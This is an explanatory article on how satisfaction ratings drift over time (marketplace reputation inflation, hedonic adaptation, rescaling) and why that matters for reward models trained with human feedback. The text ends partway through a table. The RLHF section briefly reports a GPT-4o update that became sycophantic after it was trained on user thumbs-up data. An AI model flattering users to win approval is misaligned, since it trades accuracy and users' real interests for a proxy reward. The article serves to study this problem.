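# Drift in human satisfaction ratings and its effect on AI trained on feedback

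## How human approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it mostly for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is kind. People compare answers, press a thumbs-up or give star ratings. A second model learns to predict those reactions, and the developer then adjusts the AI system to produce answers that this model predicts people will rate more highly. The method became widely known through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in late 2022.

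RLHF uses human ratings to measure quality, which works only if people keep giving roughly the same rating to the same quality. A change in that rating over time is called drift, and there are reasons to suspect it happens. Average ratings on online marketplaces have risen without a matching rise in buyer satisfaction. Psychologists have found that people get used to improvements in their lives, or come to grade their lives more strictly. The evidence from marketplaces and psychology is fairly old and firm, while the evidence about AI is newer and thinner.

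### From a comparison to a trained model

Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the three-step recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. The developer first trains a language model on examples of good replies, so that it answers questions instead of continuing the text. People then compare the model's answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which predicts human ratings. Finally, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

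Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Answer a gives four short steps. Answer b gives the same steps after a paragraph on the chemistry of tannins. A rater picks a. The reward model is usually a language model too, but developers replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, the score r. They then fit the scores to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

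P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If r(a) is 1.2 and r(b) is 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449) = 0.69. The reward model predicts that about 69 raters in 100 would choose the short answer. For each comparison in the training data, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Here the penalty is 0.37 if the rater chose a and 1.17 if the rater chose b, so choices to which the model gave a low probability change its scores the most.

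Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69 per cent. Lambert points out that only the difference between scores matters, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. A change in a rater's standards that moved both answers' scores equally would therefore not affect the comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, call the formula common and successful practice. They note, however, that it came from matching players in games, and that it was unclear why it should yield usable rewards when raters compare only a small fraction of possible answers.

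The language model then writes four new answers to the wine question, and the reward model scores them 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3. The developer updates the language model towards the first, though no person has seen any of the four. The reward model stands in for the raters, using the standards they had when they made their choices, which may have been months earlier. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on the subject, lists among the method's weaknesses that preferences drift during and after labelling, which is a problem for anyone who collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly.

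### Who rates, and in what form

Much of the data comes from paid annotators, who work from written instructions, often through a vendor. According to Lambert, labels in a typical contract arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks are mostly for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Ordinary users get no instructions or pay. They can give feedback on the answers to their own questions, but most of the time they don't.

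The form of the judgement matters as much as the person giving it. An absolute rating scores one answer, while a pairwise comparison picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. In Lambert's example, an annotator gives 4 out of 5 to a sentence about Paris being the capital of France. Shown the bare word "Paris" beside a longer answer with some history, the annotator picks the longer one. A stricter annotator might give the first sentence a 3 and still pick the longer answer in the comparison.

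Most developers train mainly on comparisons and treat absolute ratings as secondary, but the two kinds of data overlap. Raters often compare answers on a graded scale (Anthropic's early work used eight points, with no option for a tie), and developers then reduce each comparison to a winner and a loser. Absolute ratings can also become comparisons. For the UltraFeedback dataset, researchers scored several answers to each prompt and paired the best with a worse one.

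Meta has combined absolute ratings from ordinary users with pairwise comparisons by expert annotators in a single system. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether an answer would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave on a message. This is an absolute rating because users don't compare the answer with another. Users left hearts on about 0.1 per cent of messages, but the researchers raised the share to 10 per cent in the million examples they used for training. They used this model alongside a helpfulness reward model, trained with a Bradley-Terry formula on the annotators' comparisons, and a safety reward model.

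Even a rare and casual signal, such as a heart ("Love") reaction from a user, can change what a model does. In one experiment, all versions of a chatbot were trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on hearts varied. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 on hearts raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7 per cent over the version with no such weight, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 per cent.

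It is less clear whether hearts measure satisfaction. Han and colleagues chose them partly because they correlated with users returning. When the share of messages a user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that user being active in the second week were 8 per cent higher, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and returning to a chatbot is only a proxy for being satisfied with it. A message without a heart also counts as a zero, so if users tired of pressing hearts, the data would look the same as if the answers had become worse.

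OpenAI has trained on user reactions as well. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a further reward signal. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic. In its first explanation, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. OpenAI was acknowledging that the timing of feedback matters, but its explanation included no measurement of drift.

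### Human feedback in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use tasks that a program can check by verifying the answer or running tests. Where a task calls for judgement, another AI model often provides it. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert says that AI feedback eventually became the default, and cost is an obvious reason. He estimates that one piece of human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more, while an AI-written judgement costs less than a cent.

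AI companies still use human judgements, however. Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that it engages workers for "preference selection", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is vaguer. It states that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but does not mention ratings.

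The exact balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is not public. Drift in human ratings probably matters little for whether a model can prove a theorem. It matters more for tone, personal advice and how much to flatter, where there is no correct answer to check against. AI judges may not fully avoid the problem, since developers who check them against human labels could pass on whatever drift those labels contain.

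### Where drift can enter

To say where drift comes from, it helps to separate how good something seems to a person from what the person reports. Satisfaction is how good an answer or service seems to the person receiving it, before any score is given. Nobody can observe it directly. A rating is the report: stars, a thumb, a score from 0 to 100, or a choice between two answers. In symbols, an answer x gives a person satisfaction u at time t, and the person then reports a rating s:

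u = U_t(x)

s = R_t(u) + noise

U_t maps an answer to an experience, and R_t maps that experience to a score. The subscript t means that either mapping can change over time. When a rater chooses between two answers, s indicates which one they chose.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction, taken from psychometrics, between a construct (the thing one wants to measure) and an indicator (the thing one records). They also point out that people sometimes answer without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot, in which case there is no stable u behind s. The noise doesn't reliably average out either, because in experiments on two datasets of human feedback they found that inconsistency skewed ratings in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators moved mean ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale and reversed the majority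 verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. These results concern inconsistency rather than change over months, so they bear on how far to trust s at all.

Hedonic adaptation is a change in U_t. Satisfaction itself fades, or returns towards its earlier level, as a person gets used to something. For example, an answer that delighted someone in January may seem ordinary to them in June.

Two kinds of drift belong to R_t. In rating inflation, which the marketplace literature calls reputation inflation, ratings rise although satisfaction has not. In rescaling, a person gives a different score for the same level of satisfaction, for example by grading more strictly. Adaptation and stricter grading can both result from a rise in the person's reference point, the level of quality they treat as normal. A higher reference point may make the same answer seem worse to the person, or it may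 only make them grade more strictly.

Composition change moves average ratings without any individual changing, because different people are rating or because they are rating different tasks. Han and colleagues found that Meta's hearts clustered in companionship-like chat, recommendations and personal writing, so a growing share of spreadsheet questions, for example, would probably lower the overall rate of hearts even if every user kept the same habits.

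Any of these can produce the same curve. For example, suppose the average rating of a hypothetical assistant that never changes falls from 80 to 70 on a 0 to 100 scale in six months. Each of the last three columns below fully explains the fall on its own.

| Month | Average rating | Adaptation: satisfaction, with scoring fixed | Stricter grading: score given to a constant satisfaction of 80 | Composition change: share of ratings from recipe questions |
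|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 75% |
| 2 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 65% |
| 3 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 55% |
| 4 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 45% |
| 5 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 35% |
| 6 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 25% |

In the last column, people who ask for recipes always give 85 and people who ask about tax forms always give 65. In the first month, the average is 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 65 = 80. By the sixth month, the shares have swapped, and the average is 0.25 × 85 + 0.75 × 65 = 70.

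The right correction for a fall in ratings depends on its cause. If people have only become stricter graders, an analyst can add the lost points back to recover their true satisfaction. If people have adapted, adding points back hides a real loss of satisfaction. If the mix of questions has changed, the analyst should compare ratings within each type of question, such as recipes or taxes. Breaking ratings down by person and task can expose a change in the mix, but adaptation and stricter grading are much harder to tell apart, because each rating, R_t(U_t(x)), combines how satisfied a person is with how they report it. Separating the two takes other evidence about what people experience, not more ratings of the same kind.

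The drifts can also move ratings in opposite directions. Rating inflation raises the score people give for the same quality, while adaptation and stricter grading lower it. If inflation added two points a month to the assistant's ratings while adaptation took two away, the average would stay at 80 for the whole half-year, even though the raters' satisfaction had fallen from 80 to 70.

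## Why marketplace ratings rise without greater satisfaction

The most detailed evidence of rating inflation comes from a website where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. Filippas, Horton and Golden analysed more than nine years of its ratings in *Reputation Inflation* (2020). When a contract ends, the employer scores the worker from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including skills, communication and keeping to schedule, and can also write a comment. The site combines the scores into one rating and shows each worker's average rating on a public profile.

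The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. Almost half of the rise happened in 2007. The share of contracts with a perfect 5 rose from 33 to 85 per cent. Ratings below 3 were common at first and had almost disappeared by the end.

Filippas and colleagues also obtained ratings from four other marketplaces: a competing labour market, a home-sharing site, a site where people rent out a durable asset, and a service that sends a nearby provider to each customer. Average ratings rose on all four. The sites sell different things, but on each of them one person rates another after a transaction, and the rating affects that person's future business.

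Ratings could rise because the work is getting better. A site may get better at matching employers with workers, and weak workers may leave. Ratings could also rise because the mix of jobs shifts towards kinds that always earn high ratings. Filippas and colleagues checked for this by splitting the data. Ratings rose among both first-time and experienced employers, in both first and repeat contracts between the same two people, in jobs under $100 and jobs over $1,000, and in both of the two most common types of task. A changing mix therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the rise. But ratings would also have risen in all of these groups if workers had improved across the board.

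### Comparing the stars with the comments

To separate better work from easier grading, the researchers needed a second measure of satisfaction that was less prone to inflation, so they used the comments. It is harder for a worker to complain about a lukewarm tone than about a rating of 4. A cool comment also did less damage than a low rating, because the site didn't turn comments into a number that employers could use to compare workers.

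The researchers trained a statistical model to predict ratings from the text of 1,492 comments from the earliest quarter in their data. The model estimated how many stars an employer at that time would have given with a particular comment. The researchers then ran it on the comments from every later quarter. If employers had become more satisfied, their comments should have become warmer, and the predicted ratings should have risen too. The researchers counted any rise in the actual ratings beyond the predicted rise as inflation.

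In the earlier notation, a comment is a second report of the same satisfaction u. If people keep using the same words for a given level of satisfaction, a growing gap between stars and comments must come from a change in R_t, the way they turn satisfaction into stars.

The average rating in this analysis rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, while the average predicted from the comments reached only 4.25. The difference of 0.61 stars, about 68 per cent of the 0.90-star rise, was inflation. The researchers repeated the exercise with 10,555 comments from a later period, shifting the predictions to match the actual ratings at the start, and estimated that inflation made up 57 per cent of the rise.

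An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), gave lower figures, attributing at least 35 to 45 per cent of the rise to inflation. It used the same method and the same numbers of training comments, but the starting average and the predictions were different.

| Version | Training comments | Average at start | Average at end | Predicted average at end | Share of rise due to inflation |
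|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,492 | 3.75 | 4.84 | 4.45 | 36% |
| 2017 | 10,555 | 3.75 | 4.84 | 4.32 | 48% |
| 2020 | 1,492 | 3.96 | 4.86 | 4.25 | 68% |
| 2020 | 10,555 | 3.96 | 4.86 | 4.35 | 57% |

The 2020 version excludes contracts worth $10 or less, which may account for some of the difference. In the abstract of *Reputation Inflation*, published in *Marketing Science*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) attribute "much of the observed increase" to inflation without giving a percentage. That wording is safer than any single figure, since the four estimates range from about a third to two thirds.

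In *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), INFORMS's press release for the article, Filippas goes further, saying that five-star feedback increases across a variety of marketplaces and that this is not because people are more satisfied. But the researchers applied their method to only one marketplace, and even their highest estimate of rating inflation attributes about a third of the rise there to greater satisfaction.

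A simpler check, which needs no predictive model, is to compare the ratings given with identical sentences in comments from 2008 and 2015. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Ratings also rose for stock praise such as "good job" and "would hire again", though these had less room to rise. In the 2017 version, Filippas and colleagues matched 5,952 pairs of nearly identical sentences and found an average increase of 0.10 stars. Overall ratings rose by 0.35 stars between the same two years, so this comparison attributes about 30 per cent of the rise to inflation. It leaves out 2007, when ratings rose fastest.

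The comment method could be wrong in either direction. Praise in written comments can become inflated, just as star ratings can. One employer in the data called a freelancer's work the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development. If work that once earned a "good" now earns a "great", the predicted ratings will be too high and the method will underestimate inflation. The researchers therefore regard their estimates as lower bounds.

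But the method could also overestimate inflation, because many comments are stock phrases. An employer who is quite pleased and one who is delighted may both write "good job, thanks". If work improved and more employers were delighted, the comments might hardly change, and the method would count the deserved extra stars as inflation. The researchers avoid this problem by assuming that each level of satisfaction produces its own kind of comment. Better work is a less likely explanation for the ratings that accompany "terrible", unless the work described that way improved greatly between 2008 and 2015.

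### What employers said in private

The site also introduced private feedback in April 2013, according to Quartz's *good luck leaving your uber driver less than five stars*. Employers gave their usual public rating and then answered a further question, "Would you hire this freelancer again, if you had a similar project?" The site told them that neither the worker nor other employers would see the answer.

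About 15 per cent of employers answered "probably not" or "definitely not" when asked whether they would hire the worker again. In the same period, fewer than 4 per cent gave a public rating of 3 stars or less. Among those who answered "definitely not", 29.1 per cent gave the worker 1 star in public, but 28.4 per cent gave 4 stars or more. Employers who would definitely hire the worker again almost never gave a low public rating, and more than 95 per cent of them gave one in the top band, above 4.75.

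These figures show that public ratings were too generous, but not that they were becoming more generous. To test that, Filippas and colleagues used a later version of the private question. Starting in June 2014, it asked employers how likely they were to recommend the freelancer, on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while the average public rating rose slightly. The percentage changes in the two averages since the first month differed by 3.5 percentage points. The same employers gave both scores for the same jobs, so differences in the work cannot explain the gap.

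The gap could also have opened because employers became stricter in private, though the researchers think this unlikely over so short a period. They also found no sign that the mix of employers answering the private question had changed. About 81 per cent of those who left a public rating answered it, and that share was steady. If the private scores are a fair guide, satisfaction was falling, and the small rise in public ratings over those months was all inflation. The tone of the comments was improving at the same time, which suggests that they had inflated a little too.

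### Why people avoid giving bad ratings

One possible reason for generous ratings is fear of retaliation. *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026) reviews the evidence from eBay, where buyers and sellers used to rate each other and could see a rating as soon as the other person left it. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that nearly a quarter of negative or neutral reviews drew a retaliatory one. More than 99 per cent of eBay feedback is positive, but Dellarocas and Wood estimated that buyers were satisfied with only 78.9 per cent of transactions. They based this estimate on the timing of feedback and on cases where only one side left any.

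The labour market already had a safeguard against this kind of retaliation. Employers and workers had 14 days to rate each other, and the site published neither rating until both were in or the 14 days had passed. Ratings rose anyway. Fradkin and colleagues found that a similar system at Airbnb reduced the percentage of 5-star ratings by only 1.2 per cent.

Workers could still complain or refuse to work for the employer again. In a survey of the site's employers, which Filippas and colleagues cite in the 2017 version of their paper, 20 per cent said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. Employers may also not want to hurt someone who depends on good ratings for work. Filippas and colleagues combine these motives in a single "reflected" cost, the part of a bad rating's harm to the worker that comes back to the employer as trouble or guilt.

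In their model, workers are either good or weak. A good worker does a job well with probability q_H and a weak worker with the lower probability q_L. After each job, the employer gives a good or a bad rating. The next employer sees the rating, estimates the chance that the worker is good, and pays accordingly. A bad rating harms the worker by Δw, the wage after a good rating minus the wage after a bad one.

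An employer gets some benefit b from being honest but feels a fraction c of the harm to the worker. Employers who receive good work have no reason to lie about it. An employer who receives bad work gives it a good rating if

b ≤ c × Δw

Suppose that good workers succeed 80 per cent of the time, weak workers succeed 20 per cent of the time, and half of all workers are good. If every employer rates honestly, a worker with a good rating has an 80 per cent chance of being good and earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A worker with a bad rating has a 20 per cent chance of being good and earns 0.32. A bad rating therefore lowers the worker's earnings by 0.36. An employer with b = 0.1 and c = 0.4 feels this as a loss of 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144. That is more than b, so the employer gives bad work a good rating.

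If everyone starts out honest, ratings rise as more employers receive bad work and hide it. The rise is fast at first and then levels off. The researchers saw the same pattern in the marketplaces for which they had a complete history.

They also explain that ratings keep rising because each bad rating does more harm as bad ratings become rarer, which makes employers still more reluctant to give one. A 3 looks mediocre when low ratings are common, but it looks like a warning when almost everyone has a 5.

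The basic model doesn't support this last step. Its formula for the harm is

Δw(p) = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − pk²)

where p is the share of employers who are honest, θ is the share of workers who are good, and k is the chance that a randomly chosen worker does a bad job. In the example, θ and k are both 0.5, and the harm falls from 0.36 when everyone is honest to 0.18 when nobody is. A bad rating is as damning as before, but a good rating means less, so a worker loses less by not having one. With the harm down to 0.18, the employer in the example would feel only 0.072 of it and would go back to being honest. In this version of the model, inflation tends to limit itself.

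In an appendix, Filippas and colleagues change the assumptions so that bad ratings do become more damning. They add a third outcome, a disastrous job, which only weak workers produce and which employers always report. As employers stop reporting merely poor work, a bad rating increasingly means a disaster. Suppose weak workers in the example have a 10 per cent chance of a disaster. A worker with a bad rating then has a 20 per cent chance of being good if all employers are honest about poor work, but only about an 11 per cent chance if a tenth of them are. Good ratings also lose value, so the gap between the two need not grow.

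Bad ratings plausibly do more harm as they become rarer, but this depends on which failures people still report. The researchers did not measure whether the harm from a given rating grew over the years. They have better evidence for the simpler claim that people avoid giving ratings that hurt someone.

### When private scores became public

In March 2015, the site announced that it would show a new average, calculated from the private scores, on each worker's public profile. It updated this average only after a worker had received five new scores, so that workers couldn't tell which employer had given which score. Employers who feared only retaliation therefore had little reason to change their scores, but those who didn't want to damage a worker's prospects now had a reason to be more generous.

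The private scores began to rise immediately after the announcement. Better hiring could have caused this, since employers now had more information about workers. To check, Filippas and colleagues used the comments again, training a model on those written before the announcement to predict the private score. The predicted and actual scores moved together until the announcement, after which the actual scores rose and the predicted ones hardly changed.

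The effect was real but small. Across about 900,000 contracts, the gap between actual and predicted scores grew by 0.13 points on a scale that runs to 10. When the researchers compared each employer only with themselves, the gap grew by 0.14 points, so a change in who was rating does not explain the growth. In their preferred analysis, the gap jumped by 0.07 points and then widened by about 0.01 points a month.

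This result suggests that anonymity alone does not prevent inflation, but it doesn't prove that kindness was the cause. The announcement applied to every employer at once, so there was no comparison group, and the conclusion again depends on comments being a stable measure. Filippas and colleagues also suggest that workers may have started telling employers that the private scores now mattered. If so, pressure from workers, rather than employers' reluctance to harm them, would have raised the scores. In either case, the scores rose once they had consequences for workers.

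Another version of the study, *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019), estimates that the average rating would reach the top of the scale about seven years after the change if inflation continued at the same rate. That is a big assumption, since the paper's model predicts that inflation slows down.

### What perfect scores hide

Inflation is harmful mainly because the scale stops at 5. If every rating rose by the same amount, employers could get used to the new average, or the site could subtract the increase. Suppose one worker would have averaged 4.2 before inflation and another 4.8. If employers become 0.2 stars more generous, the workers average 4.4 and 5, and the difference is still visible. If the increase is 0.8 stars, both average 5, and no adjustment to the ratings can recover the difference.

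Entropy, a measure of how much an observation tells us on average, gives a rough idea of the loss. Suppose a future employer looks only at whether a rating was perfect. If a share p of ratings are perfect, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of ratings classed as perfect or imperfect is 1 bit when the two are equally common and 0 when every rating is perfect. It is 0.91 bits when 33 per cent of ratings are perfect and 0.61 bits when 85 per cent are.

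Entropy measures variety, but some of that variety may be noise. Filippas and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the variation in ratings came from lasting differences between workers. If ratings track quality, the same worker should get similar ratings from different employers within a few months. The share of variation that differences between workers could not explain rose from 0.32 in 2007 to 0.70 in 2016.

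The researchers interpret this as a loss of information about quality, assuming that the spread of ability among workers stayed the same. If weak workers had left the site, the remaining workers would have been more alike, and the unexplained share could have risen without any inflation. Still, the result fits what one would expect when most ratings are perfect.

Uninformative ratings can also hurt newcomers. *Harvesting Ratings*, a *Management Science* article about another way reputations become inflated, describes buyers who grow reluctant to try new firms, even those with good ratings. High-quality newcomers then have no convincing way to stand out, and some never enter the market.

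### Why product ratings can fall

Product ratings, by contrast, often fall over time. Filippas and colleagues cite two studies of Amazon reviews. Li and Hitt (2008) found that the people who value a product most tend to buy it early, so later reviews can be less favourable because the composition of reviewers has changed. Godes and Silva (2012) found that the average review became more negative over time, partly because earlier reviews became less useful for judging a product.

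These findings are compatible with rating inflation, at least where they concern a product's ratings after launch. The labour market figures cover a whole site from year to year. For example, a book published in 2010 might start at 4.5 stars and fall to 4.2, while one published in 2015 starts at 4.7 and falls to 4.4. The site's average can rise even though each book's ratings fall.

Product ratings may inflate less than ratings of people. A freelancer may have only a few ratings, so each one matters, and the employer has usually dealt with the freelancer personally. Someone reviewing a film or a blender has much less reason to feel guilty about a low rating. Reviewers on sites such as Yelp may also see themselves as helping other customers, which the model represents as a larger benefit b from honesty. Filippas and colleagues therefore expect inflation to be worst where people rate other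 people. Whether raters show AI systems any of the same leniency is a separate question.

Ratings on the wine site Vivino don't fit this division. Janssen and Ribar (2025), in *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, applied a similar comment-based method to about 5.45 million English-language reviews. The average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the ratings predicted from the comments stayed at about 3.77. Ratings rose by 0.20 stars among expert reviewers, whom the researchers identified by measures such as having many followers, and by 0.15 among other reviewers.

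Concern for the person being rated is unlikely to explain this rise, because reviewers are rating wine rather than someone who could complain or lose their livelihood. Janssen and Ribar mention other possible causes of ratings inflation, including social pressure and design choices that nudge people towards positive ratings.

Janssen and Ribar's sample may also have contributed to the rise. It includes at most the 100 most recent reviews of each wine. For a popular wine, those may all be from 2019 or 2020, so the 2014 reviews are disproportionately of wines that few people review. They cite separate research showing that more popular wines tend to get higher ratings on Vivino. Some of the increase could therefore come from a change in which wines the sample covers rather than from more generous reviewing.

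## Getting used to improvement and grading it more strictly

Well-being researchers have studied the two kinds of drift that lower ratings, hedonic adaptation and stricter grading, for decades. Nearly all of this research is about incomes, illnesses and life as a whole, and people may not get used to chatbots in the same way.

### The hedonic treadmill

In 1971, the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people live on a "hedonic treadmill". *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) explains that, in this theory, emotions adjust to circumstances much as the nose adjusts to a smell. People react to a pay rise or a divorce but soon return to a neutral state. They keep pursuing the next goal because they wrongly expect it to make them happier for good.

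Brickman and two colleagues published a test of the idea in 1978. They surveyed 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million in a state lottery within the past year. *Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) reports that the winners rated their happiness at 4.0 on a 5-point scale, barely above the control group's 3.8. People paralysed in accidents within the past year averaged 2.96, above the scale's midpoint.

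The figures don't support the conclusion that people adapt to almost anything, though many psychologists took them as evidence for it. Diener and colleagues calculate that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the control group, which most psychologists would consider a large difference. The lottery result is also weak, because a sample of 22 winners could easily miss a moderate effect. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed a much larger group of Swedish lottery players and found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players 5 to 22 years after the draw.

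### Two ways of getting used to something

Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish between two forms of hedonic adaptation. In one, a person's reference point moves. If f is the quality of what someone experiences and h is their reference point, then satisfaction is

u = f − h

The reference point follows past experience:

h today = a × (f yesterday) + (1 − a) × (h yesterday)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly people adapt. Their reference point never moves when a is 0, and they compare today only with yesterday when a is 1.

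Frederick and Loewenstein give an example that could describe an encyclopedia seller who is used to three sales a day. In the example, *a* is 0.5.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (f) | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reference point (h) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Satisfaction (u) | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

A seller is pleasantly surprised to make five sales on Tuesday. Twelve sales on Wednesday raise the seller's expectations, so five sales on Friday are disappointing. By Sunday, the disappointment has almost gone.

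The other form is desensitisation, in which people respond less strongly to everything. A simple way to write it is

u = k × (f − h)

where k shrinks and h stays where it was. The table below compares the two, starting with a reference point of 3 and a k of 1.

| | Satisfaction from 5 sales | Satisfaction from 12 sales | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Reference point rises to 5 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
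| Desensitisation: k falls to 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Both changes make five sales less satisfying. A seller whose reference point has moved still cares as much as before about the difference between a good day and an average one, but a desensitised seller cares half as much.

A moving reference point can make people more sensitive to small differences. Frederick and Loewenstein imagine a new prisoner who is so miserable in a seven-foot cell that a nine-foot cell would hardly seem better. Once the prisoner gets used to the small cell, the larger one becomes worth striving for. This effect requires a curved version of the formula, in which differences matter most near the reference point.

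The simple formula also implies that an average experience gives no pleasure, but people enjoy an average pizza. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest adding a constant for things that are enjoyable in themselves. They also point out that a single memorable experience can raise someone's standards for years, and that expectations matter as well as past experience. For example, prisoners often find the last part of their sentence the hardest, presumably because they have started comparing prison with freedom.

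### Where adaptation stops

People adapt to some things more than others. Frederick and Loewenstein found good evidence that most prisoners adjust to prison after a difficult start, but little evidence that people adjust to noise. In one study, residents near a new highway were as irritated after sixteen months as after four, and the share who thought they would never get used to it had risen from 30 to 52 per cent. Some pleasures also last. Among 900 cosmetic surgery patients, 70 per cent were satisfied after three months and 85 per cent after four years.

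Diener and colleagues describe studies that followed the same people for years and compared their satisfaction before and after an event. Germans who married were happier for a short time and then returned to roughly their earlier level. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover almost completely. Divorce and unemployment also had lasting effects. Lucas used two large surveys to follow people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. They showed very little sign of adapting, and those with the most severe disabilities ended up 1.2 standard deviations below their earlier satisfaction.

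Almost all of these findings rely on the scores people give. If a paralysed person and a healthy one both rate their happiness at 80 out of 100, they may be equally happy, or the paralysed person may be using a more modest standard. Frederick and Loewenstein call this problem "scale norming", another name for rescaling. They note a similar dispute over experiments with weights. People call the same weight "very heavy" after lifting light ones and "very light" after lifting heavy ones, although it probably feels much the same.

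One way around the problem is to measure what people do. In an experiment that Frederick and Loewenstein describe, injured veterans kept a finger in hot water for as long as they could. Those with more severe past injuries lasted 58 seconds, compared with 27 seconds for the others. They also took longer to call the sensation painful. This suggests that they really felt less pain, though they may only have believed that a person should put up with more of it.

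### One score, two explanations

The dispute matters most for a puzzle that the economist Richard Easterlin described in 1974. At any given time, richer people report being happier than poorer people, but as a country grows richer, its average reported happiness often stays the same. In Japan, for example, real income per person rose fivefold between 1958 and 1987 with no increase in reported happiness.

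Easterlin's explanation was adaptation: people's aspirations rise along with their incomes, so they end up no more satisfied. The rival explanation is that people do become more satisfied, but their idea of a good life improves too, so they need more satisfaction to give the same score. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, express the difference in two equations. In the notation used earlier, with h for the reference point, they are:

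Adaptation: s = R(U(x, h))

Rescaling: s = R(U(x), h)

A higher reference point reduces satisfaction itself in the first equation, but in the second it affects only how people turn their satisfaction into a score.

Suppose someone rates their life 7 out of 10 in 2000 and again in 2020, after becoming much richer. Their satisfaction may have stayed at 7. Or it may have risen to 8.75 on the scale they used in 2000, while the best life they can imagine rose from 10 to 12.5. Since 8.75 is 70 per cent of 12.5, they would still answer 7. Any other level of satisfaction would also fit, given a suitable change in the scale. This is an identification problem, because one observed score depends on two unknowns.

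### A corrected history of American satisfaction

Prati and Senik looked for extra information in people's memories. Between 1959 and 2008, pollsters asked Americans to imagine a ladder with the worst possible life at the bottom (0) and the best possible life at the top (10), and to say which step they were on and which they had been on five years earlier.

In the surveys from 1959 to 1963, the average answer was 6.59. In the next five years it was 6.81, but people rated their lives five years earlier at only 5.92, lower than the 6.59 recorded at the time. If people remember how satisfied they were, the meaning of the ladder's steps must have changed.

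Prati and Senik add 0.12 to the remembered score, making it 6.04, because people tend to underrate the past slightly even after two weeks. They convert the new scores to the old scale in two ways. If the whole ladder has shifted upwards, each new score is 0.55 points higher on the old scale (6.59 − 6.04), so 6.81 becomes 7.36. If the bottom has stayed in place and the ladder has stretched, each new step is 1.091 times as large as an old one (6.59 / 6.04), so 6.81 becomes 7.43. Repeating this for each period puts the whole series on the 1959 scale.

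| Period | Reported at the time | Remembered from five years earlier | Corrected, if the ladder shifted | Corrected, if the ladder stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–63 | 6.59 | 5.91 | 6.59 | 6.59 |
| 1964–68 | 6.81 | 5.92 | 7.36 | 7.43 |
| 1969–73 | 6.52 | 5.62 | 8.13 | 8.43 |
| 1974–78 | 6.56 | 5.55 | 9.02 | 9.75 |
| 1979–83 | 6.57 | 5.84 | 9.63 | 10.75 |
| 1984–88 | 6.50 | 5.86 | 10.15 | 11.68 |
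| 1989–93 | 6.49 | 6.07 | 10.45 | 12.23 |
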